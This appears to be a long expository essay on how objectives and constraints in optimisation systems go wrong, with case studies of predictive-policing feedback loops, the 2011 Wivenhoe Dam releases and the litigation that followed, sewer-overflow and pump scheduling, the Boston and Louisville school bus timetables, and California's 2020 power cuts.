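Suppose the two areas have the same incident rate, but the urn starts with 90 red balls and 10 black ones because of where officers went in the past. The officer visits A nine times as often and finds about nine times as many incidents there, so the new records seem to confirm the old ones. In the long run the share of red balls settles at a random value, most likely near 90%, and collecting more data does not correct it.

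If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that when a visit finds an incident 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, the city will eventually send every patrol to B, though this can take a very long time. Starting from a large and evenly split set of records, B would receive 60% of the visits only after A's records had grown nearly sixtyfold. When rates are this close, old mistakes that persist are probably the more practical worry.

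The drift is faster when the rates are further apart or old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents, giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier area. Within 1,000 simulated days, all patrols were going there.

Reports from residents greatly reduce the error, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. When residents' reports and officers' discoveries are weighted equally, the paper's formula gives the busier area a share of about 60%, only three points too high. But this assumes that residents of both areas report incidents at the true rate, and the paper cautions that this assumption probably makes the result look better than it is.

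The proposed correction is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% go to B, the city ignores 90% of the incidents found in A and 10% of those found in B. If the two areas have equal incident rates, the remaining records are split evenly between them. In simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the correct shares, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The city could instead keep every record but give it less weight the more often officers visit the area. Neither method works for a place that officers never visit.

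Boston met a related problem with Street Bump, a pothole-detection app it released in 2012. The app used a phone's motion sensor to detect when a car hit a bump and sent the location to the city. Smartphones were then less common among poorer and older people, so a repair schedule based on the raw counts would have favoured streets where more drivers had the app. This is a biased sample rather than a feedback loop, because repairing a street does not change who owns a phone. A loop would form if people whose potholes got fixed kept using the app and the others gave up. Dividing each street's bump count by the number of trips app users made there would correct for uneven use, but not for streets where no user drove. Boston dealt with that by first giving the app to its road inspectors, who covered the whole city.

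## Reservoirs, pumps and sewers: the Brisbane flood of 2011 and everyday water scheduling

A dam operator's plans do not affect where rain falls, so reservoir control lacks the feedback loops that complicate road control. If a dam release makes a flood worse, the likely causes are the operator's aims, the predictions, or the way people applied them. All three came under suspicion after January 2011, when the operators of Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, Australia, released large amounts of water into a river that was already in flood. An inquiry and two courts spent the next decade examining the operators' decisions.

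### How engineers ran the dam

Wivenhoe can store about 1.2 billion cubic metres of drinking water, with room for nearly 2 billion more of floodwater. Operators run it together with the smaller Somerset Dam upstream. Two tributaries that no dam operator controls join the river further down. Lockyer Creek enters just below Wivenhoe, and the Bremer River enters near the suburb of Moggill, 16 hours' flow downstream. From there, the water takes another ten hours to reach the city centre.

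The *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2009), from the state-owned water company Seqwater, ranked five aims for managing floods: keep the dams from failing, protect urban areas, minimise disruption to rural life (mostly from flooded bridges), finish with the reservoirs full, and limit harm to river wildlife. Engineers chose among four strategies to pursue these aims.

| Strategy | Predicted lake level (m) | Main concern | Limit on flow (m³ per second) |
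|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 | Rural bridges | 1,900 from the dam |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 | Shifting from bridges to the city | River no higher than its natural peak, and at most 3,500 at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 | The city | 4,000 at Moggill, if possible |
| W4 | Above 74 | The dam | None |

The strategies followed the aims in reverse order. When the lake was low, neither the dam nor the city was in danger, so engineers could try to keep bridges open. Even within W1, they let more bridges flood with each quarter-metre rise in the lake. Above 74 metres, protecting the dam took priority, because Wivenhoe is mostly rockfill and would probably collapse if water flowed over the top.

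Very little of this was automatic. More than 100 field stations sent rain and river readings to computer models, which estimated how much water would reach the dams. Engineers ran the models, chose a strategy themselves and told staff at the dam which gates to open. The senior engineer could depart from the manual after trying to consult two officials. The manual was therefore a written objective for people to carry out, and its effect depended on how they read it.

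### The flood

The Supreme Court of New South Wales set out the events in detail in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). After a very wet December, the engineers stopped flood releases on 2 January with both lakes still above their normal full level. Forecasts worsened from the next day, and heavy rain fell on 5 January. The engineers declared a new flood event on 6 January but released nothing until the following afternoon, after water from other sources had covered Burtons Bridge. They then kept releases low enough to spare the remaining bridges until midnight on 10 January. They never flooded a bridge during the event by choosing to release more.

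Between 9 and 11 January, 350 to 400 millimetres of rain fell above the dams. By 10 am on 11 January, water was flowing into Wivenhoe at more than 10,000 cubic metres a second. With the lake above 74 metres, the engineers kept opening the gates until they were releasing 7,464 cubic metres a second. The lake stopped rising at 74.97 metres, less than a metre below the level at which an emergency spillway would have started to wash open.

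The flow at Moggill peaked the next day at 10,420 to 10,700 cubic metres a second, of which the dam supplied between 4,200 and 5,300. The other 5,100 to 6,500 was above the 4,000 at which homes begin to flood, so some of the city would have flooded even if the dam had contributed nothing to the peak.

### What earlier releases would have achieved

Releasing water early makes room for later rain. An extra 1,000 cubic metres a second for two days would have freed about 173 million cubic metres, enough to hold back the inflow of 11 January for almost five hours. That could have lowered the peak considerably, but only if the operators had saved the space for the worst rain.

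The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry, which the state government set up that month, hired the consultants WMAwater to test alternatives. *Review of Hydraulic Modelling* (Babister, Gray and Hardwick Jones, 2011) simulated several with a river model built by Seqwater's own consultants and corrected after WMAwater found faults in it. The model reproduced the 2011 flood well, but nobody had checked it against other floods.

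| Alternative | Change in peak level at Moggill (m) | Change in peak level in central Brisbane (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to W4 16 hours earlier | −0.3 to +0.4 | −0.1 to +0.3 |
| Begin with Wivenhoe at 75% of its normal full level | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Release up to the limit throughout W3 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Follow a release plan optimised for this flood | −0.9 | −0.4 |

Babister and colleagues considered the last plan unrealistic because it required far better knowledge of the coming flood than anyone had, even with forecasts. The third plan was more plausible but also needed some foresight. They concluded that, given the manual and the information available, the engineers had come close to the best possible result.

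For comparison, the case study *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)* cites modelling in which the two dams together cut flood depths in Brisbane by 1.5 to 3 metres. The dams did much more good than harm. But a few tenths of a metre can determine whether water enters a house, so these results do not rule out that better operation would have kept many buildings dry.

### A contradiction in the manual

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry (2012) found that the engineers had not complied with the manual. According to Seqwater's report on the flood, they switched directly from W1 to W3 at 8 am on 8 January, when the lake passed 68.5 metres. The commission concluded that this account was reconstructed afterwards, and that the engineers first thought of leaving W1 on the afternoon of 9 January. It asked the state's misconduct watchdog to investigate.

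The watchdog, now called the Crime and Corruption Commission, cleared the engineers in August 2012. Its legal adviser had found that the manual contradicted itself about W2. The flowchart had engineers use W2 if they expected flows to stay below 3,500 at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill. The definition four pages later also required them to keep the river below the peak it would have reached without the dam. On 8 January those natural peaks were 530 and 770, and the dam was already releasing 940, more than either. Engineers following the flowchart would have been in W2, but to meet the definition they would have had to cut releases as the lake rose, or skip to W3.

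This helps explain why the engineers gave inconsistent accounts, but it does less to explain the flood. If they had followed the definition of W2, they would have released less water on 8 January and left less room for the rain that followed.

### Why two courts disagreed

About 6,870 people and businesses joined a class action led by the owner of a flooded sports shop. In 2019 the trial judge, Robert Beech-Jones, found the engineers negligent and held Seqwater, the state and the state-owned contractor SunWater liable for their conduct.

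The judge criticised the engineers for, in effect, ignoring forecasts. They based releases on rain that had already fallen and planned at most 12 to 15 hours ahead. They assumed that no more rain would fall upstream of the dams, yet held water back in case it fell downstream. Both assumptions biased them towards releasing too little water. The judge also criticised them for giving bridges priority over the city, contrary to the manual's ranking. The judge saw these as failures of approach rather than slips under pressure, because the engineers had helped to write the manual.

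The court relied on simulations by Ronald Christensen, a civil engineer, to decide what competent engineers would have done. The judge rejected some of the bolder simulations, including two that would have lowered the lakes by up to the amount that four days of forecast rain could refill. The key simulation the judge accepted, Simulation C, began on 2 January and let the lakes fall below their normal full level only by as much as the next day's forecast rain would refill. The court found that the shop would have stayed dry with those releases.

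This conflicts less with the findings of Babister and colleagues than it seems to. Simulation C started releasing water days before most of their alternatives departed from the actual operation, and it made room for floodwater by drawing on the drinking water supply. The judge also had not read the commission's report, which was not in evidence.

Queensland and SunWater settled for A$440 million in 2021. Seqwater, which the court had held responsible for half the losses, appealed and won that September. According to a summary by Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that represented the flood victims, the appeal judges held that the trial judge had applied too strict a standard. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly think it reasonable. Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021) notes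 that the agreement among four experienced engineers counted against finding Seqwater's conduct that unreasonable.

The appeal court also read the manual differently from the trial judge, who had accepted Christensen's method of predicting the lake's level as if the gates would stay shut. Suppose the coming rain would lift the lake to 69 metres with the gates shut, but only to 68 with modest releases. On Christensen's reading, the engineers must move beyond W1 and may have to flood the bridges, while on the appeal court's reading they can stay in W1. The appeal judges objected that Christensen's reading would have engineers protecting the city when it was in no danger. Without the assumption that the gates would stay shut, they found no breach in the releases of 6 to 10 January.

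Seqwater lost its argument about weather forecasts, so the appeal does not support the view that engineers could leave them out. In April 2022 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to the legal journal Hearsay. The final result is therefore that Seqwater was not liable under a lenient test, which does not mean that the releases were the best available.

### Was the order of aims wrong?

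The manual ranked homes above bridges, as almost anyone would. Changing the order would not have helped, because a ranked list cannot specify how much risk to the city justifies closing a bridge. Taken literally, the ranking means that any chance of urban flooding, however small, outweighs the certain loss of every bridge. Operators who followed it would cut off rural communities whenever heavy rain was possible.

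A workable objective must specify how much disruption is acceptable for a given reduction in flood risk. Suppose early releases would close the bridges for a few days at a cost of A$2 million, and a flood in the city would cost A$2 billion. The releases are then worthwhile if they reduce the chance of the flood by more than one in a thousand. The manual instead used water levels as a proxy for danger. Levels predicted from forecasts give some warning, but the engineers relied on levels based on rain that had already fallen, which give very little.

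The table of simulations shows roughly how much this mattered. Releasing up to the W3 limit from 8 January is approximately what the engineers would have done if they had disregarded the bridges from that morning. It would have lowered the peak by 0.7 metres at Moggill and 0.3 metres in the city centre, which is a substantial reduction but not enough to prevent the flood.

The strategies had a second fault. Under W3 the engineers tried to keep the flow at Moggill below 4,000 cubic metres per second, and under W4 they had no limit. Damaging releases on 10 January might have avoided worse ones the next day, but the manual gave no guidance on accepting a small flood to prevent a large one. Babister and colleagues recommended raising the target flow in steps and comparing strategies by the average yearly damage they would allow across floods of all sizes. Switching to W4 earlier would not have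 solved the problem by itself, because opening the gates too quickly would have raised the peak.

Forecast error also contributed, since more rain fell than forecasts had generally indicated. A perfect forecast would have helped a good deal, but only if the engineers had used it. It is hard to tell how much their judgment contributed and how much the manual's wording did, because judges who studied the manual for months disagreed about what it required. The most defensible conclusion is that Seqwater ranked its aims sensibly but left the trade-offs between them too vague, and that the engineers, left to interpret them, favoured the bridges for too long.

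According to a database kept by the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, the commission asked Seqwater to reconsider when engineers should release water based on forecasts and how to define "urban inundation". The state then tested alternative strategies on many historical and simulated floods. After asking the public for comments, it chose "Alternative Urban 3", according to the Queensland Government's *Flood mitigation studies and dam reviews*. Seqwater no longer uses W1 to W4.

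How full to keep the lake is a trade-off that still depends on values. Starting with the lake a quarter lower would have helped about as much as ignoring the bridges, but the region had been in severe drought from 2001 to 2008. Residents who fear running out of water may reasonably want a fuller lake than those who live beside the river.

### Pump schedules and old water

Everyday water scheduling is more automated than the operation of Wivenhoe Dam was, and its mistakes are usually smaller. Apart from pressure and fire reserves, the main concern with cheap pumping is how long the water sits before anyone drinks it, because bacteria can grow once the chlorine is gone.

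The average time water spends in storage is the average volume stored divided by the flow. Suppose a district uses 10,000 cubic metres a day and its operators keep about 2,500 in a tank, so water stays there for six hours on average. A cost-minimising schedule fills the tank to 8,000 overnight and lets it fall to 2,000 by evening, which raises the average volume to about 5,000 and the average stay to 12 hours. If chlorine halves every day, water loses 16% of it in six hours and 29% in 12, but the extra loss does not appear in the electricity bill.

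The cheap schedule can also shorten the average wait, depending on what it replaces. If the operators had previously kept the tank full, the average wait would have been 19 hours, and the cheap schedule would have reduced it. The cheapest pump may also be further from the customers, in which case the water spends longer in the pipes.

A limit on water age would deal with this, but it makes the model much harder to solve, because the age at each tap depends on flows throughout the network over the previous days. A simpler rule is to make each tank drop to a low level once a day, which refreshes the water but leaves less in reserve for fires or power cuts.

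### Choosing where sewers overflow

Many older cities carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes. In a heavy storm the pipes fill, and the excess spills into rivers or the sea so that it doesn't back up into buildings. Real-time control uses sensors, gates and pumps to move water towards parts of the system that have room. The obvious objective is to minimise the total volume that overflows.

The total volume of overflow does not determine where the sewage is released. Suppose a storm sends 30,000 cubic metres into each of two districts' sewers, and a shared pipe can take 40,000 to the treatment works. The other 20,000 must overflow. One district's outlet is on a large river and the other's is beside a beach, where each cubic metre does five times as much harm.

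| Overflow at the river (m³) | Overflow at the beach (m³) | Total overflow (m³) | Harm (river overflow = 1 per m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

All three plans are equally good by the stated objective, though one does five times as much harm as another. A trivial difference could then decide which one the controller picks. If pumping from the river district reduced overflow by a few cubic metres, the controller would send all the sewage to the beach.

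Engineers can correct this omission by weighting the overflow at each outlet by the harm it causes. But if the weights are fixed, in every storm the controller will send as much overflow as it can to the outlet with the lowest weight. People who live beside that outlet may object that they bear the whole city's overflow, much as drivers at the Minneapolis ramps were delayed for the benefit of those already on the freeway. A cap on the overflow at each outlet would spread the burden but increase total harm.

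There are few well-documented failures of these kinds, perhaps because operators' constraints and overrides work well. Slightly stale water, or a spill that moves from one outlet to another, may also be much harder to notice than a flooded shop.

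## School bus schedules in Boston and Louisville, 2017–2023

Boston published a new school timetable in December 2017 and withdrew it about two weeks later. Louisville, Kentucky, introduced one in August 2023 and closed its schools after one day. Both plans came from optimisation software, but they failed for different reasons. A founder of the company Louisville hired had led the research in Boston.

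### Choosing routes and start times together

Districts stagger school start times so that a bus can drop children at one school and then collect children for another. Most Boston schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. A 1990 policy required schools to rotate through these times every five years, but the district never enforced it.

The resulting timetable was unequal and bad for teenagers. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later. Poorer high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods.

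The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had won a contest that the district held to improve its bus routes. Their program first assigns children to stops within walking distance. For each school it then draws up several sets of trips, some with few buses and long rides, others with more buses and shorter rides. The cheapest routes for one school may keep a bus too long to serve the next, so the program picks the set for each school that helps buses serve as many schools as possible. It then links the trips into a daily schedule for each bus. In tests on invented districts, drawing up two sets per school instead of one cut the number of buses by 20%.

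Planning full routes for every possible timetable would take far too long. The program instead scores how well each pair of schools' trips would fit together at given start times, and uses these scores as a proxy for bus costs. It adds the district's other aims, each with a weight:

minimise the sum of (weight × cost) over all aims

The district chose how to weight its goals after consulting residents. It wanted more high-school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and savings on buses that could be spent in classrooms, all achieved fairly. Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. Their proposed timetable cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would have freed as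 much as $18 million for classrooms.

### The missing cost of change

The School Committee, which governs the district, approved the new policy unanimously on 6 December 2017. Families then learned their schools' new times. WBUR (2017) reported that the times would change at 105 of the city's 125 schools. Some elementary schools would start about two hours earlier, according to CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*. Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018* gives start times as early as 7:15 a.m. and dismissal times as early as 1:15 p.m. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In *Read Boston superintendent’s letter* (2017), Chang wrote that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

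One problem was that the published aim for elementary schools counted a finish after 4:00 as bad but treated a finish at 1:15 as just as good as one at 3:00. Parents told GBH (2017), a local broadcaster, that early finishes would shift the cost of after-school care to them. Suppose care costs $10 an hour and a child needs two more hours of it on 180 days a year. The family would pay an extra $3,600 a year. For 5,000 such children, the total would be $18 million, as much as the district hoped to save.

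Families pay for after-school care every year, while the disruption from a schedule change is mostly a one-off, as parents change their shifts and childcare. Suppose a school with 400 pupils starts at 9:30, and starting an hour earlier would save one bus, while starting two hours earlier would save two. A bus costs about $100,000 a year, judging by Boston's savings. Suppose too that a one-hour change costs families $200 per child, but a two-hour change costs them $1,500 per child.

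| New start | Bus savings per year | One-off cost to families | Net gain after one year | Net gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 (no change) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 8:30 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $420,000 |
| 7:30 | $200,000 | $600,000 | −$400,000 | $400,000 |

A model whose objective includes only buses selects 7:30. If the objective also includes disruption, the model selects 8:30 over a five-year horizon and 7:30 over six years or more. The families who bear the disruption are not the ones who benefit in year six, so using a longer horizon doesn't settle whether the change is fair to them.

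Bertsimas and colleagues knew how to account for this disruption. The options they explored with the district, listed in their technical appendix, included a penalty for moving a school from its current time, and officials could choose how steeply the penalty grew with the size of the move. Limiting these moves was not among the district's main aims. Chang's letter suggests that the district would have given this more weight if it had foreseen the effect on families, so it counts as an omission under the test of what decision-makers would have changed.

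*Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) notes that changing start times has social drawbacks and proposes shortening bus rides instead, which also lets children sleep longer.

### Who loses when a timetable becomes fairer

A penalty for changing start times favors families who already have good ones. In Boston these were disproportionately richer families, so a heavy penalty would have preserved much of the inequality the district wanted to remove. Because the number of buses was limited, some schools had to start early, so moving the high schools later meant moving younger children into the early slots.

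Chang defended the plan as the most equitable for the whole school system, but the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups said it would disproportionately harm families of colour, Metro reported. Both positions make sense, because the plan could give poorer schools a fairer share of the better schedules while its early finishes did the most harm to parents who could not leave work at 1:15 p.m. or pay for childcare.

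The fairness formula in the technical appendix allows this problem. It squares the difference between the average unpleasantness of start times in two groups of schools. If poorer schools score 0.6 and the others 0.4, the penalty is 0.04. It falls to zero if the poorer schools improve to 0.4, but also if the others worsen to 0.6. Other terms in the objective can discourage the second outcome, but they cannot correct for a start time that is harder on one family than another unless someone measures the difference. The district's survey had a low response rate in schools with many disadvantaged pupils, and Bertsimas and colleagues say it did not show whether poorer parents wanted different times because of their jobs.

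They respond that no timetable could have pleased everyone. At one school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents preferred that time, but no other time had broad support either. Small gains in average satisfaction across the city would have required dozens of extra buses. They also argue that the old approach of changing a few schools at a time favours the most vocal and best-connected ones, and that the model can include any legitimate concern families raise. Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture."

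This is a good defence of the mathematics but a weaker one of the claim that the community had agreed on the objective. Residents had endorsed general aims, such as later high school start times, before they knew how those aims would affect their own mornings. Some of the dispute was therefore about values, and a penalty for schedule changes would not have resolved that part.

### The bus routes that Boston kept

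The routing work began before the dispute and continued after it. With the existing start times, the program could serve Boston with 530 buses instead of the 650 needed when staff designed routes by hand. The district removed only 50 in the first year to make the transition smoother, which saved almost $5 million while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district used the program again the following year.

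The district also left margins for error. The program treated travel times as fixed, but it scheduled buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell when unloading might take only three. Experienced staff then adjusted the routes. Arthur Delarue, one of the three researchers, told Route Fifty (2019) that the staff's work with drivers, principals and parents "cannot be replaced".

Bertsimas had started a company, Dynamic Ideas, which developed software for other districts, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. The company later traded as AlphaRoute under John Hanlon, the Boston district's former chief operating officer.

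### What Louisville asked for

Jefferson County Public Schools, which has about 93,000 pupils in and around Louisville, hired the company in 2021 because it was short of drivers. The district ran 770 bus routes in 2021–22, and the plan it adopted for August 2023 used 567 buses. It was also introducing a school-choice scheme while letting many pupils stay at their current schools. Two leaders of the transport plan estimated that the scheme alone would require about 100 more routes. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, a review commissioned by the school board after the first day went wrong, found that nobody had required the scheme's planners to check whether the bus system could handle it.

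The district asked AlphaRoute to increase efficiency in order to give older pupils later starts, make buses less crowded and shorten rides. In its notes, AlphaRoute restated these goals as reducing the number of buses and starting most middle and high schools after 8:00. Prismatic Services criticises the company for ignoring crowding and long rides. The criticism about crowding is slightly unfair, since AlphaRoute allowed fewer older pupils per bus than the district had. Ride times had only an upper limit, so the program could lengthen rides up to that limit without penalty.

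AlphaRoute also changed several of the district's estimates. The district itself put the question marks in the table, which suggests that its staff were unsure of the figures.

| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time at each stop | 60? seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each child | 10? seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | 15–20? minutes | 5 minutes |
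| Arrival before afternoon dismissal | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes was the old target | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

Magnet schools are specialised schools that draw pupils from across the district.

On a run with 12 stops and 50 children, the stops take about 20 minutes by the district's figures and about ten by AlphaRoute's. If the district was right and the bus has no spare time, it reaches its first school five minutes after the bell. The delay grows by ten minutes with each run, so the bus reaches the second school 15 minutes late and the third 25 minutes late.

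### The first day

The pattern on 9 August 2023 was similar. Among morning arrivals recorded by GPS, 45% were late at schools starting at 7:40, 74% at those starting at 8:40 and 82% at those starting at 9:40. The system may have wrongly counted some buses as late, but probably not most of them. In the afternoon, 16% of recorded arrivals at schools were more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Some children got home at nearly 10 pm, according to the television station WDRB.

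Besides its faulty loading times, the plan had no stops for about 1,500 of the pupils who had stayed at their old schools, and it omitted two schools almost entirely. It treated some daycare centres as ordinary homes, and one principal said that a bus had left 40 children half a mile from their daycare centre. At other stops, children had to cross large roads without a crosswalk.

The plan was also demanding for drivers. As many as 90% of afternoon runs differed from the morning ones, because AlphaRoute believed this would reduce the number of buses needed by 10%. Drivers new to an area received route sheets of 30 pages or more, instead of the usual 12 or so, and the sheets didn't include directions from the depot to the first stop. They had no more practice time than in an ordinary year.

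The district planned too cautiously for ridership. It had no regular counts of who rode, so it planned seats for every eligible child, and some buses probably made trips for children who never came. Better counts might have freed buses to make up for the optimistic timings.

AlphaRoute blamed changes to its plan, saying the district had added 5,000 stops, an increase of about 15%, without updating travel times or the buses' later trips. Prismatic Services' estimates imply that almost all of these stops were needed to correct AlphaRoute's mistakes. Both accounts can be true, since necessary stops still take time. But if the 2,500 extra morning stops were spread evenly over roughly 1,500 runs, each run would gain fewer than two. At two minutes per stop, that would add about three minutes to a run, much less than the ten in the loading example. The delay could be longer on some routes if the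 stops were concentrated there.

The company also disputes that it was late. The district had expected the final routes between March and May but received them around 17 July. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), AlphaRoute says it delivered a final product in May and the district then asked for an entirely new solution with new data. The review's timeline records an "initial solution" on 8 May, which gives this account some support.

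### After the failure

The district closed its schools the next day. Elementary and middle schools reopened on 18 August and high schools on 21 August, according to WDRB (2023). The district also bought routing software from another company. In December the buses drove 45% more miles than a year earlier, and 76% of the principals surveyed said transport was worse than the year before. The district later decided to stop carrying pupils to magnet schools. According to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024), the district accepted nearly all the review's recommendations in its formal response but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them.

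More time might have prevented the failure, but better timings alone would not have, because children would still have been missing from the plan. The transport department's coordinators found many of the faults soon after they saw the routes in July, but leaders had kept the department out of the planning and refused its director's request to join. Days before term, the district had a list of more than 70 schools where it expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. It had once planned to start with a small number of schools in August 2022, but chose to change everything at once a year later.

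However, more time would not have produced more drivers. With realistic loading times, the plan would probably have needed more than 567 buses, and the district would have had to decide before term which students to stop carrying. Louisville was therefore mainly a case of model error and hasty introduction, but the objective made the error more damaging. Minimising the number of buses removes the idle time between runs that absorbs delays. Boston had kept 70 more buses than its program calculated it needed.

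Louisville's teenagers also gained less than the district had promised. Ten high schools and 12 middle schools kept their 7:40 start. Prismatic Services suggests that some swap start times with nearby elementary schools. Atherton High School, for example, could swap with two of three neighbours that start at 9:40. This would let Atherton's students sleep longer, but it would make the younger children start two hours earlier, as Boston's plan would have done.

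## Electricity scheduling and power cuts: California 2020, Texas 2021, Spain and Portugal 2025

Grid operators build a safety margin into their scheduling models, as a constraint that some power plants must be ready to produce more than their scheduled output. They need this margin because electricity supply must match demand from second to second, and a grid that drifts too far out of balance can shut down altogether. The margins failed in California in 2020, in Texas in 2021, and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. The models' goal of minimising cost explains little of what went wrong.

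### How operators choose which plants run

The day before, plant owners offer to sell electricity for each hour at a price. The operator's program looks for the cheapest combination of offers:

minimise the sum of (offer price × output + start-up cost) + (penalty × size of any broken limit)

The schedule must match supply to demand in every hour, keep the flow on each power line within its limit, and hold enough capacity in reserve to replace a large plant that fails. It must also stay within each plant's physical limits, such as how fast the plant can raise its output.

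Suppose a city needs 1,000 megawatts (MW). Plant A offers 800 MW at $20 a megawatt-hour, plant B offers 600 MW at $50 and plant C offers 500 MW at $200. The cheapest schedule takes 800 MW from A and 200 MW from B, and costs $26,000 an hour. But if A failed, B could add only 400 MW. Plant C takes hours to start and cannot run below 100 MW, so it can help only if it is already running. With B and C each running at 100 MW, the two could add 900 MW between them, enough to replace A, but the schedule would cost $41,000 an hour. The program will never choose this more expensive schedule unless the reserve constraint requires it, and will never schedule much more reserve than the constraint requires, so much depends on whether the constraints are right.

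In a real shortage, no schedule can respect every limit, so a model with only strict constraints would have no solution. Engineers therefore attach a penalty price to most limits, and the program tends to break the ones with the lowest penalties first. Cutting exports and failing to supply local customers carry different penalties, so whoever sets the penalties decides who goes short.

The California Independent System Operator, or CAISO, which runs most of the state's grid, repeats the calculation in stages. The day-ahead market matches sellers' offers with the amounts buyers request. In a reliability check, CAISO then replaces the buyers' requests with its own demand forecast and orders more plants to be ready if the requests were too low. On the day itself, it runs the program again at 15-minute and five-minute intervals.

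### California: exports during a shortage

During a heat wave across the western United States, California's grid operator, CAISO, told utilities to cut about 1,000 MW of demand on the evening of 14 August 2020 and 500 MW the next evening. These were the state's first such cuts since 2001. CAISO began restoring power after about an hour on the first evening and about 20 minutes on the second, though the utilities reportedly cut more, and for longer, than it had asked. CAISO's *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), written by its independent market monitor, gives the most detailed account of how the software handled those evenings.

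The table illustrates the problem using round numbers. Supply and true local demand are both 46,000 MW throughout, but utilities bid for only 43,000 MW in the day-ahead market.

| Stage | Local demand (MW) | Exports (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead market | 43,000 requested | 3,000 | Everything appears to fit |
| Reliability check, as intended | 46,000 forecast | 0 | The check cuts the exports |
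| Reliability check, as it worked | 46,000 forecast | 3,000 | The exports go through despite the shortage |
| Real time | 46,000 needed, 43,000 supplied | 3,000 | Local customers are 3,000 short |

Between 6 and 7 pm, the utilities' actual requests covered 97% of forecast demand on 14 August and 94% on 15 August, which left 1,527 MW and 2,866 MW to find in real time. The Columbian's *A combination of factors caused California's rolling blackouts in August* gives a higher figure of about 3,400 MW, from a preliminary analysis by CAISO and two state agencies. Under-scheduling is a normal way for utilities to manage their exposure to prices, and the reliability check exists partly to correct for it.

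The check failed because of how CAISO combined two runs of the program. The scheduling run uses the penalties to decide which schedules to cut. The pricing run replaces them with values inside the market's price limits, so that the resulting prices make economic sense. According to CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2020), the scheduling run cut exports in August but the pricing run did not. CAISO took its final schedules from the pricing run. It had adopted this practice to keep schedules and prices consistent in its markets, and then applied it to the reliability check, where that reason was not relevant.

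A second rule made things worse in real time. The day-ahead market ranked exports below local demand unless they were backed by plants that California was not counting on for its own supply. But any export that cleared the day-ahead market, backed or not, then ranked above local demand in real time. An unbacked export first requested on the day would have ranked below it. In each of the three hours with power cuts, close to 3,000 MW of unbacked exports had priority over local demand.

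Some people also blamed "virtual" trades, in which traders sell power day-ahead that they do not have and buy it back in real time. CAISO suspended these trades from 18 August, partly because they could make room for exports that no real plant could supply. The monitor re-ran the market without them and found that they had mostly let more local demand clear on the evening of 14 August and had increased the real generation scheduled on 15 August. On 17 August they had let more exports through. Virtual trading was therefore probably not a main cause of the cuts, although the monitor wrote in its report's summary that it let extra exports through on both 14 and 15 August.

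CAISO's operators could have stopped exports manually, but they stopped only about 90 MW on 14 August and 30 MW on 15 August. They had some reason to hesitate, because stopping an export can also stop an import that depends on power flowing the other way along the same line, and a neighbour who loses power may refuse to help later. During the power cuts, CAISO received an average of 1,346 MW on the first evening and 530 MW on the second through a real-time market with its neighbours, much of it from the same areas of Nevada and Arizona that were buying the exports.

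Even if the neighbours had retaliated by withdrawing all of it, stopping 3,000 MW of exports would have left California about 1,650 MW better off on the first evening and 2,470 MW on the second, more than CAISO asked utilities to cut. The exports therefore look large enough to account for the power cuts. But this calculation leaves out other imports that might have stopped, and stopping the exports would have moved part of the shortage to Nevada and Arizona, which were in the same heat wave.

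### California: capacity that existed on paper

Correcting the priorities would not have given the region more electricity. California required utilities to contract for enough capacity to meet a typical year's peak demand plus 15%, and they counted about 51,000 MW for August. Demand on 14 August peaked at about 46,750 MW, so by that count the state had over 4,000 MW to spare.

The monitor found that 6,100 to 8,200 MW of this capacity was missing from the real-time market in the critical evening hours of the August and September heat waves. Solar and wind were counted as 4,300 MW but delivered only about 1,800 MW between 6 and 8 pm on the days of the cuts. The state had rated them by their output at the hour of highest total demand, when the sun was still fairly high, but the hardest hour to supply now comes later. On 14 August, demand minus solar and wind output peaked at 6:51 pm, almost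 two hours after total demand, and solar and wind output fell by more than 5,400 MW in between.

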